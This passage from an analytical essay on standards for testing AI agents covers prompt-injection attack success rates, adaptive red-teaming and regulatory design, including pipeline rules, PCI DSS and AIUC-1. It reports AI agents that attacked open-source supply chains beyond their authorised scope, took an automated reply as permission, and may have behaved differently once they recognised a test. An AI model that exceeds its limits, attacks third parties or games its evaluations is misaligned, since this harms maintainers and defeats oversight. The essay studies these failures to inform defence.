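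These rates don't measure the risk to an ordinary user. The competition's attackers could read the whole conversation and knew which tool call they had to cause, whereas a criminal would have to find that out. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, and they didn't test attackers who adapt over a longer exchange. The organisers switched off extended reasoning in most but not all of the models, which makes some comparisons between models less fair.

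### Old attacks and new ones

The choice of attacks can matter more than the number of trials. CAISI tested an agent built on an October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which resisted published attacks better than most models of its time. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the British institute then used some of the workspace tasks to write new attacks for this model and tried them on tasks they had set aside. The success rate rose to 81%, and the attacks also worked in the other three settings.

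The model is now two years old, but the gap between 11% and 81% is still relevant. A company that had tested its agent only with published attacks would have reported that it was fairly secure, even though a few people could make it fail most of the time.

Nasr and colleagues found the same gap in 12 published defences, most of which had come close to a 0% attack success rate in their developers' own tests. The researchers attacked them with an automated loop that proposes an attack, scores the response and revises the attack. They also recruited more than 500 people for an online competition. Most of the defences failed against more than 90% of these adaptive attacks. For example:

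- Two defences that mark or repeat the user's instructions, so that the model pays more attention to them, went from as low as 1% on fixed attacks to over 95%.
- A model trained to resist injections went from 2% to 96%.
- The most resistant of the four detectors still let 71% through.

An automated attack on one defence succeeded 76% of the time without knowledge of how the defence worked and 95% of the time with it. On a selected set of scenarios, an automated search succeeded in 69%, while the human participants together succeeded in all of them. A required test should therefore give testers a description of the safeguards and include skilled people as well as software.

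The researchers tested whether attackers could break each defence, and deliberately did not limit the computing power used or measure how hard each attack was. An insurer or a bank would want to know how hard an attack is, because a defence that takes a week to break will still stop many criminals. The researchers also tested most defences one at a time, whereas a product may combine several of them with limits on what the agent can do. But adding more detectors did not solve the problem. Nasr and colleagues conclude that a test can never prove a defence robust, and can only show that a strong attempt to break it failed.

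Fixed attacks are still useful for checking that old weaknesses have not come back, if the tester chooses them well. Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks on all 13 models and two others. Attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time against each of the other models. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weaker models, never worked on Opus. A regression test built from attacks on weak models would make a strong model look safer than it is.

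Repetition also matters for regression tests, because an attack that worked once often fails the next time, even against the same model. If a known attack still works half the time, a single rerun will miss it half the time, but five independent reruns will all miss it only about 3% of the time.

Developers have started to include this kind of testing in their technical reports for new models. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the Gray Swan competition as a recurring event that had run six times by August 2026. It also describes a three-week bug bounty that pays people to find successful injections against production agents. A production agent includes both the model and the software around it, so it is closer to what a customer buys than the model alone.

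### What NIST's proof establishes

In June 2026, NIST announced a mathematical proof that no finite set of guardrails, the rules and filters meant to keep an AI system within its policy, can withstand every adversarial prompt. If the proof is right, no standard could certify an agent as immune to such attacks. The proof appears in Apostol Vassilev's *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025), which *IEEE Security & Privacy* published in May 2026. It adapts Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which showed that a finite set of mathematical rules cannot prove every true mathematical statement.

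Vassilev assumes that a system's policy divides prompts into acceptable and unacceptable ones, and that a secure system blocks every unacceptable one. There are infinitely many unacceptable prompts, since anyone can make a new one by putting a harmless sentence in front of an existing one. He then considers a checker, a program that accepts a statement only if it can verify a proof of that statement.

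The proof uses the statement "every program that outputs the prompt x is longer than n", where n is a large number. Only finitely many programs have length n or less, so they output only finitely many prompts, and the statement must be true of infinitely many unacceptable prompts. Suppose the checker could verify it for some prompt. A program could then search through all prompts and proofs until it found such a prompt, and output it. This program consists of a fixed amount of code plus the number n, which takes about log₂ n bits to write, so for large n the program is shorter than n. That contradicts the verified statement, so the checker can't verify the statement for any prompt.

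The unverifiable statement is about how long a program must be to produce a prompt, not whether the prompt is harmful or whether a filter would stop it. Vassilev's inference that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy therefore does not follow from the argument above. A filter that rejects every prompt could not verify the statement either, yet it would stop every attack. Such a filter would be useless, which suggests that a proof that attacks always get through would need an assumption about how much useful work the system must still do. Vassilev's extension of the result to real systems, which limit prompt length, has the same gap.

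The conclusion may still be true of any agent worth using. The experiments by Nasr and colleagues are better evidence for it than the proof, though they cover only 12 defences. The proof also gives no method of attack, success rate or cost, as Vassilev partly acknowledges when he says it leaves room for developers to harden their systems. A company could not cite it to excuse failing a particular test. The proof also defines security by which prompts get through, so it doesn't address what an attacker can do afterwards. For example, a malicious prompt can't make an agent send a payment if the agent has no access to a payment system.

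NIST's practical advice does not depend on the proof. It recommends that organisations keep searching for new attacks, update their guardrails and limit the damage when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make finding an attack require more resources than attackers have. A test could measure this if testers recorded how much time and computing power each successful attack took.

### Tests for out-of-scope actions

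In a test for out-of-scope actions, the tester sets a task with limits, makes it hard to complete within them, and records whether the agent goes beyond them. The test needs no attacker or planted instruction. After agents in earlier exercises attacked real open-source projects, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) at AISI turned those incidents into a test of this kind, described in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*.

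A language model wrote 100 scenarios in which an agent faces a difficult hacking exercise and internet access appears to have been left on by accident. Most scenarios open with a summary of earlier attempts, all of which failed, because agents on long tasks routinely continue from summaries of their earlier work. A second language model, Claude Opus 5, simulated the responses of every tool and website, so nothing the agent did could reach a real system. The researchers ran each scenario five times, for up to 200 turns per run, with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off.

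The most serious outcome was a supply-chain attack, in which the agent tries to get malicious code into software that other people use. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports these attacks in 29.2% of runs for GPT-6 Astra, 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, which faced fewer scenarios. Some runs reached their limit before the agent could finish an attack, so Souly and colleagues treat the rates as lower bounds for this test.

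The test results are useful for comparing models and finding out what changes their behaviour, but they are not estimates of how often customers will see such attacks. The instructions for writing the scenarios included advice on which situations tend to provoke this behaviour, and OpenAI's safeguards would probably have blocked much of it.

The wording of the task strongly affected how often Astra acted against out-of-scope targets. In the ten scenarios where it had done so most often, it did so in 26 of 50 runs. After the researchers added the sentence "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope" to the instructions, it did so in 4 of 49. With so few runs, the true rate with the added sentence could be anywhere from about 2% to 20%, and the range should be wider still because several runs shared a scenario. Adding the sentence takes almost no effort, so operators should do it, but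 they should not rely on it when a single failure could compromise other people's software.

In the same ten scenarios, Astra asked for permission to take a specific action in 82% of runs. The test software always gave the same automated reply, which told the model to proceed using its best judgement. The model treated this as permission in 44% of runs. The reply is a common default in agent tests, but people can dispute what the agent did wrong after receiving it. A reply that clearly refused permission would test whether the agent obeys, which is a simpler requirement to write.

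OpenAI's own results rank the two models in the opposite order. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, a post by the security vendor Socket, reports that in OpenAI's test GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did. Both sets of results could be accurate, since a model may stay within its limits on one kind of task and exceed them on another. But if a standard required only "a test for out-of-scope actions", a developer could choose a test that its model passes. To prevent this, the standard would have to specify the scenarios, or at least who selects them.

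### When a model recognises the test

Models sometimes detect that they are in a simulation. Astra found real errors in AISI's simulation, such as a bug in a simulated CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to block automated programs. It also reported errors that the researchers couldn't confirm.

Test results can be misleading if the model recognises that it is being tested. It may behave better because it expects someone to check, or worse because it concludes that nobody real will be harmed. Souly and colleagues think that awareness of the simulation may have caused some of Astra's attacks, though they still find the behaviour concerning.

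Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, had tried to insert malicious code into a real project. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the incident in a simulation. The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the exercise. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend counting bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model suspects a simulation. This seems right, because an agent that wrongly decides real people are simulated could make the same mistake at work.

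If a model suspects it is being tested, its good behaviour is much weaker evidence, because the suspicion might be causing that behaviour. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree over whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they knew they were being tested. A standard therefore can't be based on the assumption that training explains the improvement.

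Testers can also replay a real incident from just before the agent went wrong. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, by Kumari, reports that Anthropic restarted the Mythos 5 transcript from a chosen point. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. These rates apply only once an agent has reached that point. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs of the original exercise, or about 21%. A replay makes a good regression test because the tester does not have to wait for a rare chain of events. However, another model might go wrong after a different series of events, and future models may recognise an incident that the press has described in detail.

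Records of what agents have already done avoid some of these problems, but reviewers have to find the failures in them. Anthropic found its models' first three break-ins by searching about 141,000 transcripts, but the search missed a group of transcripts that contained a fourth. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a second search of about 481 million transcripts, in which Claude reviewed the 9.2 million flagged by an initial scan. The second search found no other case as serious. This is somewhat reassuring, but the search relied on one of Anthropic's own models to judge the others.

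### What a pass can certify, and for how long

A regression test can show that known attacks, or replays of known incidents, succeed against a particular version of an agent no more often than a stated rate. It is cheap enough to repeat, and every company can be given the same test. It provides little evidence about new attacks. AISI makes a similar point about tests for out-of-scope actions. Help Net Security quotes the institute as saying that past incidents are valuable for assessing models, but that the problem of finding failures no earlier model has shown is still unsolved.

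A certificate based on an adaptive test can state only that named testers, with a certain amount of time, computing power and knowledge of the safeguards, found no successful attack or found attacks at a certain rate. Without those details, a pass is nearly meaningless, because a weak tester would also find nothing. A committee should therefore specify the testers' resources and knowledge before setting a pass mark.

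Checks of the surrounding system can support firmer claims, because they don't depend on how the model interprets a sentence. A tester can confirm that the purchasing agent's mailbox rejects unapproved addresses, whatever the agent has read. AISI (2026) applies the same principle to its own test environments, saying they must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. But such checks can't show that an agent uses its permitted tools properly. In the competition's email scenario, the agent was allowed to mark messages as read, so permission limits would not have stopped the attack.

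All three results can get better or worse when the developer updates the model. On AISI's test, the rate of supply-chain attacks was more than four times as high for Astra as for GPT-5.6 Sol. The old attacks that Dziemian and colleagues reran succeeded 45% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% of the time against the newer Gemini 3 Pro. Settings can matter too. The same attacks worked on Kimi K2 30% of the time with extended reasoning on and 35% of the time with it off. A company that uses another developer's model should therefore record the exact version and settings it tested, and find out about any changes before they happen.

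After an update, the company should rerun the regression tests before the new version is used. It also needs a new adaptive test, because attacks designed for the old model may miss the new one's weaknesses, as the jump from 11% to 81% in CAISI's study showed. A check that the mailbox rejects unapproved addresses stays valid as long as the settings and the services behind them stay the same. But a check that relied on the agent failing to find a way out does not stay valid, because a more capable model might find one.

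The result of an adaptive test also goes out of date even if the agent doesn't change, because attackers keep learning. One family of nearly identical attack texts in the competition worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models, so a single discovery can weaken many products at once. There seems to be no established figure for how long a result stays useful. Gray Swan's organisers planned to repeat their competition every quarter, and in the summer of 2026 they held it in June, July and August. An annual test would miss whatever attackers learned between tests, so a company should also retest when someone publishes an attack that works on similar agents.

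## Should a standard prescribe the safeguard or the result?

A standard could require every company to run a filter against hidden instructions, or it could limit how often such instructions may succeed and let each company choose its own defence. An inspector can check for a filter by looking at the system, but to check a limit on successful attacks, the inspector has to test the agent, and the results of such tests are uncertain. Regulators of pipelines, power grids and card payments have faced the same choice, and some have changed their minds.

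### Four kinds of rule

Writers on regulation use dozens of overlapping labels for rules. *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design*, a chapter in a 2018 US National Academies report on safety in high-hazard industries, replaces them with two distinctions. A rule can require an action (a means) or a result (an end), and it can target one cause of a problem (narrow) or the problem as a whole (broad).

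| | Commands an action | Commands a result |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Prescriptive: install a particular type of valve | Outcome-based: show that everyone can leave the building within a set time |
| Broad | Management-based: set up a safety programme and follow it | General duty: keep the workplace free from recognised hazards |

A general duty gives a company a reason to prevent accidents through the threat of a penalty or lawsuit afterward. It doesn't specify in advance what the company must do.

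The label "performance-based" causes most of the confusion. It usually means a narrow rule about results, but regulators and companies also apply it to management-based rules because both kinds leave the choice of technology open. A management-based rule requires the company to assess its risks and write a plan, and doesn't let it substitute another activity, but it sets no level of safety that the plan must achieve.

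### The case for each

With a prescriptive rule, a company knows when it has done enough. Several of the people Sahin and colleagues interviewed said small power companies want that certainty. *Which Cyber Regulations Fit Which Sectors?* (Healey, 2023) quotes a rule that lacks it, a US Department of Defense requirement that companies correct flaws "in a timely manner". A company could fix a flaw within a month and still be penalized for not fixing it within a week. One head of security told Healey that heads of security want specific rules even when their companies don't, and Healey adds that clear rules help protect them from prosecution for weak controls.

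Supporters of outcome-based rules argue that companies know their own systems best and will find cheaper or better methods if they are free to choose. A company can also replace an old method without waiting for a committee to amend the standard. US presidents have told agencies to prefer such rules since at least 1993. However, *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese, 2017) found that the arguments for them were still mostly theoretical, and that they can work badly when regulators can't define, measure or monitor the result they want.

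Volkswagen's emissions scandal is the best-known failure of a standard that prescribes the result. The rule limited what came out of the exhaust, and the company built a device to defeat the testing equipment. An agent could also behave differently in tests than in use, even if its developer were honest, because some models recognise when they are being tested.

Coglianese and Lazer's *Management-Based Regulation* describes the third approach as directing organisations to plan towards a public goal while leaving them flexibility in how they reach it. It suits risks that are hard to assess and come from many different kinds of company. Healey thinks most of cybersecurity fits that description. The market for agents seems to fit it too, since a purchasing assistant and a coding agent have different tools and can do different kinds of damage. Its weakness is that a company can follow every required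 step and remain unsafe. The National Academies warn that such rules don't necessarily require any demonstrable improvement in safety.

### What happened to the pipeline rules

In May 2021, a ransomware attack on the US company Colonial Pipeline shut down its 5,500-mile system for nearly a week. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which regulates pipeline security, responded with the first mandatory cybersecurity rules for pipeline operators. *Cybersecurity Regulation* (Dempsey, 2022) describes what followed.

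The TSA's directive of July 2021 was highly prescriptive. Operators had to reset every password in their office systems by 25 August and every password in the equipment that runs the pipelines by 23 November. They also had to install software fixes within 30 days of release. A version of the rules that Healey quotes shortened this deadline to 15 days for critical flaws on CISA's list of exploited vulnerabilities. Operators said they could not meet the requirements and that the rules ignored how their systems worked.

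A year later the TSA replaced the directive with one that covered only critical systems, meaning those whose compromise could disrupt operations. Operators could set their own schedule for changing passwords, provided they documented other protections for any critical system they left out. They could also decide how quickly to install each software fix, as long as they ranked the fixes by risk and gave priority to flaws on CISA's list. This flexibility addressed the risk that a fix would itself interfere with the equipment that runs a pipeline. The TSA also dropped a requirement for allowlisting, which permits only approved programs to run, and replaced weekly antivirus scans with a general duty to monitor for threats.

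The government and the industry praised the new directive as performance-based. Dempsey objects that a rule can't be performance-based if nobody can measure the performance, and argues that most of this directive is management-based. For example, it requires operators to reduce the risk from unpatched systems but doesn't specify by how much.

Dempsey contrasts it with the US rule on child-resistant medicine caps. A cap passes if, in a panel of 200 children aged 42 to 51 months, at least 85% can't open it within five minutes and at least 80% can't open it within ten. The rule describes the test in 13 pages, including when to tell the children that they may use their teeth, but doesn't prescribe a design for the cap. It also allows up to 15% of the panel to open the cap within five minutes. Dempsey observes that nobody seems ready to adopt a binding rule that requires companies to keep out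 85% of attackers.

Healey classifies the directives differently. He calls the old deadlines for software fixes among the most performance-based cyber rules ever written, because they were specific and measurable. Dempsey's classification is more useful here, because installing a fix is an action, while the result the TSA wanted was fewer disrupted pipelines. A company could meet every deadline and still have its pipeline disrupted by an attacker with a stolen password. But the disagreement shows that asking for "results" doesn't settle much, since a committee still has to decide how close the measured result should be to the harm.

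Neither writer has figures on whether the change reduced successful attacks, so the episode is better evidence about what companies can carry out than about what makes them safer.

Dempsey's objection is weaker for agents than for pipelines, because a tester can count how many hidden instructions succeed against an agent, much as cap testers count how many children open a cap. But a hired tester may be much less skilled than a criminal, whereas the children on the panel closely resemble the children the cap has to stop. Criminals can also study an agent for weeks and share what works, which young children don't do with a new cap. A limit on an agent's attack success rate would therefore have to specify the attackers' skill, time and knowledge as carefully as the cap rule specifies the children's ages.

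### Problems that remain under full compliance

Prescriptive rules should at least be reliable when companies follow them completely. In *Compliance Cautions*, Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues (2020) looked for security problems that would remain in an organisation that followed a standard exactly. They read three American standards line by line: the tax authority's rules for protecting tax data, version 3.2 of the card industry's PCI DSS, and one of the power grid's CIP standards. At least three researchers examined each standard, and they discarded any problem they could not all agree on.

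They found 148 problems. Some rules were out of date. The tax rules, for example, required people to change their passwords regularly, which encourages them to write the new ones down. Two sections of PCI DSS could discourage companies from installing particular protections, because a company that installed them had to pass extra checks by the assessor.

Four experts reviewed 49 of the problems. They confirmed 36, thought 10 plausible and rejected three. All but one of the confirmed problems came from the tax and card standards. The grid expert confirmed only one of nine and called seven plausible, partly because other CIP standards, which the researchers had not considered, cover some of the gaps. The experts also described protections that made many of the problems less serious in practice. The audit shows that compliance leaves gaps, but it didn't compare compliant organisations with others,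 so it can't show that the standards are ineffective.

The causes of the problems found in the audit suggest that it isn't an argument against prescription. In 76 of the 148 problems, the standard left out details that a company would need to carry out the process securely, and in another 24 the wording was ambiguous. About two thirds of the problems therefore came from rules that weren't specific enough. PCI DSS, for instance, required companies to correct weaknesses found in a test attack but set no deadline and didn't specify who was responsible. More precise wording would fix that without changing the type of rule.

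All four experts had seen auditors use the standards as checklists, although NIST says that such documents were never meant for this. A committee writing rules for agents should expect auditors to treat its rules the same way. It also needs a channel for people to report errors in the rules. None of the three standards had one when Stevens and colleagues tried to report their findings. They contacted the tax authority nine times in three months and received only automated replies. The organisations that run the public registers of software flaws turned them away because a standard isn't software. The card industry did respond to the findings by changing one section in the next version of its standard.

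### How more rules can lead to less security

A company that spends more on complying with rules may spend less on finding its own weaknesses. *Economic Impacts of Rules-based versus Risk-based Cybersecurity Regulations in Critical Infrastructure Providers*, by Massacci, Ruprai and colleagues, models this trade-off for companies that transmit electricity. Under rules-based regulation, the authorities choose the security measures, audit them and fine companies that lack them. Under risk-based regulation, a company chooses its own measures and pays a penalty if an attack succeeds. Risk-based regulation in this sense is closest to a general duty in the National Academies' scheme, so the model doesn't directly compare prescriptive rules with management-based ones.

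In slightly simplified notation, the company's payoff is:

S − R − K − F(R) − L × P(A, R, K)

S is the money the company receives from customers or the state. R is what it spends on complying with rules, and K is what it spends on risks it has identified itself. F is the expected fine for failing an audit, which falls as R rises. L is the company's loss from a successful attack, including fines, and P is the probability of such an attack. P rises with the attacker's effort, A, and falls as the company spends more on either kind of security, though each extra pound helps less than the one before. The attacker's payoff is the expected reward minus the cost of the effort, so the attacker gives up if success becomes too unlikely.

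The regulator can change the audit fines and the penalties for a breach. If both are low, the company does nothing. If the penalties for a breach matter enough, it studies its own risks and spends money on the most serious. If the pressure to comply is much stronger, it spends only on complying with the rules. The company switches abruptly between these responses at certain combinations of fines and penalties, so a small additional rule can have a large effect.

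Suppose a company can spend £10 million a year on security and uses £4 million to comply with rules. New rules cost it another £5 million, leaving £1 million for the weaknesses it found itself, and it may decide that a separate risk team is no longer worth having. If the new rules address less serious weaknesses than the ones it has stopped working on, the company becomes less secure while its audit results improve.

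This result depends on a fixed budget. Regulators often cap what electricity companies can charge, whereas a large AI developer can spend more on security if it has to. The model better fits a small company that builds agents on someone else's AI. The evidence also calls for caution, because the researchers had to try a range of values for attackers' effort and expected gains, which nobody can observe. They calibrated the model with National Grid, which operates under both systems in Britain and the United States, and one of the researchers worked there. The company knows the subject well but has a reason to prefer fewer rules.

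The security managers who helped with the study tended to favour having less experienced companies follow detailed rules while more experienced ones manage their own risks. The researchers leave open how to separate the two groups.

### One objective, two ways to meet it

Version 4.0 of PCI DSS lets companies choose between two approaches to most of its requirements. Under the defined approach, a company does what the requirement says, and the assessor follows a printed test procedure. Under the customised approach, the company meets a stated objective with a control of its own design. The objective for payment-page scripts is that unauthorised code can't be present in the page the customer's browser displays. A company could meet that objective without keeping the inventory the defined approach requires.

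The customised approach creates more work because the company must document its control, analyse the risk and show that the control works, and the assessor has to design a test for it. This option is meant for companies with mature risk management, and merchants that assess themselves by questionnaire can't use it. The card industry's division is therefore similar to the one that security managers in the electricity study favoured, except that qualifying companies can choose whether to use the customised approach.

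A similar choice could help agent developers who find a better design than the committee had in mind. It would also put a lot of trust in the assessor. An assessor who has to invent a test for an unfamiliar defence against prompt injection could easily choose attacks that the defence happens to stop.

### Why prompt injection has no standard fix

A committee can safely prescribe a safeguard if the safeguard removes the weakness. For example, a standard could require parameterised queries to prevent SQL injection, an older attack on websites that use databases. The attack is possible when a website inserts whatever a visitor types into a command written in SQL, the language many databases use. An attacker types text that the database reads as part of the command, and can then copy or change the data. Parameterised queries send the visitor's text separately from the command, so the database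 never treats it as an instruction.

David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argues that the resemblance between SQL injection and prompt injection is misleading. His *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the NCSC published in December 2025, concludes that prompt injection may never be fully prevented in the way SQL injection can be. A database handles commands and data separately, and a programmer can enforce the separation. A language model has only a sequence of text, from which it predicts what comes next. If a job applicant hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve it for interview, nothing inside the model marks that line as data. Developers can train the model to give such lines less weight or label the CV as outside material, but these measures only make the attack less likely to work.

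He suggests treating the model as a "confused deputy", a security term for a component that can be tricked into using its authority for someone who lacks it. Ordinary confused deputies can be repaired, but he argues that language models are inherently confusable. Designers should therefore assume that an attacker may gain control of the model's output and use ordinary software to limit the consequences. He passes on the principle that when a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. An agent reading a stranger's email could then access only what the stranger could.

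David C writes that there is a "good chance" that prompt injection will never be properly prevented. That wording allows for a different kind of model that does separate instructions from data. Even if one eventually appears, companies need protection in the meantime, so his argument still supports a limit on damage. He also says that if a company can't tolerate the remaining risk, the task may not be suitable for a language model, a consequence that standards rarely state.

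### One requirement written four ways

The purchasing agent from the earlier example reads suppliers' web pages and can send email. To stop hidden text on those pages from making the agent leak a contract, a committee could write any of the following clauses. The wording and numbers are illustrative and don't come from any existing standard.

1. Named safeguard: The company must pass all outside text through a filter for injected instructions before the agent reads it, and must update the filter every month.
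2. Maximum attack success rate: Independent testers, with 80 hours and a full description of the safeguards, must succeed in no more than 1% of their attempts to make the agent send company data to an unapproved recipient. The agent must still complete at least 90% of a set of ordinary purchasing tasks.
3. Limit on a deceived agent: After the agent has read outside text, no company data may reach an unapproved recipient, even if the agent does everything the attacker wants.
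4. Duty to manage the risk: The company must identify what outside text its agent reads and what an attacker could do through it, adopt suitable measures, and review them every year and after every incident.

The filter clause is prescriptive and the last clause is management-based. The maximum rate and the limit on a deceived agent are both outcome-based, but the first limits how often the attacker can trick the agent and the second limits what the attacker gains by doing so.

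| | Filter | Maximum rate | Limit on a deceived agent | Duty to manage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ease of checking | High | Low; needs skilled testers | Fairly high, if the tester knows every route out | High for the documents, low for their quality |
| Easiest way to game it | Install a cheap filter | Hire weak testers | Approve too many recipients | Copy another company's plan |
| Main cost | The filter | Repeated testing | Redesign and a less flexible agent | Expert staff |
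| How soon it goes out of date | Quickly | Slowly, but the test needs updating | Slowly | Very slowly |
| Protection against new attacks | Weak | Moderate | Strong against leaks, none against misuse of permitted actions | Depends on the company |

When researchers broke Microsoft's Copilot with EchoLeak, it already had a classifier for injected instructions, so it would probably have satisfied the filter clause. David C warns against relying on filters that look for known attacks, since there are endless ways to rephrase an attack. Monthly updates would help against attacks that someone has already reported. The clause's main advantage is that a two-person company could buy a filter and comply the same day.

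The maximum rate allows companies to use any defence, including ones not yet invented, but the number is hard to choose. The medicine-cap rule can accept some failures because each child represents a separate household, but one attacker can send the same agent hundreds of emails, so even a 1% rate may let a determined attacker through. A rate of zero would be impossible to demonstrate and might exclude every useful agent. The requirement to complete ordinary tasks stops a company from passing with an agent that refuses to read web pages. Skilled testing is expensive, and a small company would have to pay for it again after a major update.

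A tester doesn't have to trick the model to check the limit on what a deceived agent can do. David C points out that the worst an injection can do is whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. The tester can therefore take the model's place, use its tools and permissions with dummy data, and try to get a file out. Like other checks of the surrounding system, this test stays valid until the company changes the tools or permissions.

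In EchoLeak, the data left through a service on an approved domain, so a system could have met a clause requiring only a list of approved domains and still leaked the data. The illustrative clause requires that no data reach an unapproved recipient, and a tester who tried the trusted services would have found the leak. The clause could still fail if the tester checked only the list.

A company could meet the limit by dividing the work between two agents. One would read the suppliers' pages and return prices, which ordinary software would accept only if they were numbers within a plausible range. The other, with access to the mailbox, would receive those numbers but not the pages. This design is somewhat less flexible, because the second agent wouldn't receive other details, such as a supplier's offer of free delivery, unless someone had added a field for them.

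The limit does not prevent harm that an agent can do within its permissions. A supplier's hidden text could still make the first agent report a false price, and the company might then choose the wrong supplier. No data would leave, so the clause would not apply. A maximum attack success rate could cover this case if the testers also tried to distort the agent's advice.

Only the duty to manage the risk would make the company consider false prices even if the committee hadn't mentioned them. It would also let the company conclude that an agent shouldn't handle large contracts at all. But an auditor can't easily tell a careful analysis from a copied one. Dempsey describes how such checks end up testing only whether a policy exists, not how good it is or whether anyone follows it.

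### When to combine them

US pipeline safety rules use different kinds of requirement for different dangers. Corrosion affects all steel pipes and has a well-understood remedy, so the regulator prescribes that remedy. Operators must protect the steel, generally with a low electric current. Excess pressure depends on many design choices, so the regulator provides a formula for the maximum safe pressure and lets engineers choose the steel and the wall thickness. The chance that a farmer's plough will hit a pipe depends on where the pipe runs, so each operator must write its own programme to prevent damage. Dempsey recommends the same approach for cybersecurity.

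For prompt injection, the main requirement should be a limit on what a deceived agent can do, wherever the agent can leak private data, move money or delete records. The committee should also require companies to manage the risk, because it can't foresee every task they will give to agents. It should require adaptive tests and make companies report the attack success rate to their customers, but it should be reluctant to set a maximum rate until different testers can get similar results from the same agent. It should recommend filters but not require them, because a requirement would mostly ensure that companies buy a filter, whether or not it stops attacks.

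Weak statistical evidence supports combining directive and management-based rules. Thaw (2014), in *The Efficacy of Cybersecurity Regulation*, studied 2,107 data breaches reported in the United States between 2000 and 2010. Healthcare and financial organisations already had management-based federal rules when states began to require all organisations to notify people of breaches. Thaw treats the state laws as directive regulation because their exemptions in effect told companies which safeguard to use. From about mid-2008, reported breaches fell nearly four times as fast in other sectors as in healthcare and finance. He infers that healthcare and finance had less room to improve because the earlier rules had already improved their security, and concludes that combining the two kinds of rule works best.

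The same figures also fit a less favourable explanation, that healthcare and financial organisations were slower to improve. The decline in those two sectors was not statistically significant, and nobody knows how many breaches went unreported. According to the National Academies, regulators usually combine management-based rules with narrower ones, but that doesn't show that the combination works.

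Combining rules isn't always worthwhile. Shared factory passwords had one cause and one inexpensive remedy, so also requiring a risk assessment would have added little except paperwork. Combining rules makes sense when a problem has several parts that no single rule covers, as with an agent that can both leak a contract and misreport a price.

The main burden is the staff time compliance takes. One organisation that worked with Stevens and colleagues had assigned 10% of its workforce to compliance. At another, preparing for a single audit occupied the compliance team and several technicians for about four months. Each additional type of requirement calls for separate evidence and creates new disputes. Judging by Massacci and colleagues' model, a company on a fixed budget may give up its own security work to comply. A committee could reduce the burden by accepting one set of records for several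 requirements and by publishing a simple design, such as the two-agent arrangement, that small companies could copy and treat as sufficient.

Large developers should have to meet limits on damage, even though they might seek an exemption from detailed rules by arguing that they already manage their risks well. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are among the most experienced companies in the field, and agents from all four broke into other organisations' systems in 2026. A developer with a good record could reasonably have more freedom in how it meets the limit, as under the card industry's customised approach, but it should still have to pass the test.

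## What do current standards for agents require to be tested?

Of the standards discussed here, only AIUC-1 requires companies to have outsiders test their agents on a fixed schedule. It is a private standard written by AIUC, whose co-founders want repeated incidents to lead to required tests. Public standards bodies have more authority, but their documents either let companies decide how often to test or are still drafts.

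### What AIUC-1 contains

The 15 July 2026 version has 51 requirements in force, which AIUC groups under data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and society. Which requirements apply depends on what the agent does. Each requirement has a list of controls, some of which a company "should" have and others it "may" have. AIUC also keeps a public registry of the evidence auditors look for.

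Six requirements call for tests by someone outside the company. They cover:

- adversarial inputs, including prompt injection
- tool calls
- harmful outputs, such as offensive content or dangerous advice
- out-of-scope outputs
- other high-risk outputs named in the company's own list of risks
- hallucinations, meaning false statements that a model presents as fact

Five of these tests must take place at least every three months. The same interval for testing adversarial inputs appears only in the list of controls.

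The first two tests are the most relevant to agents' recurring failures. "Out-of-scope outputs" covers cases where, for example, a customer service agent discusses politics. Out-of-scope actions come under the test of tool calls instead, in which the assessor checks whether the agent takes unauthorised actions, reaches restricted information or makes decisions beyond its intended role.

A seventh requirement is that the company itself test an agent before deploying it or making a change that needs formal approval. The company should document the results, assess the risk of any problems and have a named person approve the release. The other 44 requirements mostly concern safeguards, policies and records, though a few mention testing. For example, companies should simulate attacks on the public connection points of their AI systems. A company can use test results from the developer of the underlying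 model to show that an agent won't help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction.

AIUC-1 combines different kinds of rules that regulators use. Its requirement to filter inputs in real time is prescriptive, while its requirement to prevent one customer's data from reaching another specifies a result. Its requirement to list risks is management-based. EchoLeak bypassed this kind of input filter in Microsoft's Copilot. AIUC-1 makes measuring the filter's accuracy optional, so a company could meet the requirement with a poor filter, although the quarterly test of adversarial inputs might reveal the problem.

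AIUC describes at least five whole requirements as optional, including, surprisingly, the one that lets users pause or stop an agent. Human approval for sensitive tool operations is also a supplemental control. AIUC went further in its advice to the Financial Stability Board, recommending that staff be able to pause an agent and that this ability be tested.

### What a company has to do to pass

The published requirements set no maximum attack success rate. After an adversarial test, a company should assign someone to fix each weakness, set a deadline based on its severity and track the repair, but the requirements don't specify which results would disqualify it from certification. AIUC decides that when it reviews the test results and the auditor's evidence. Two agents with quite different attack success rates could therefore both be certified, and a buyer who saw only the certificates couldn't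 tell which one resists attacks better.

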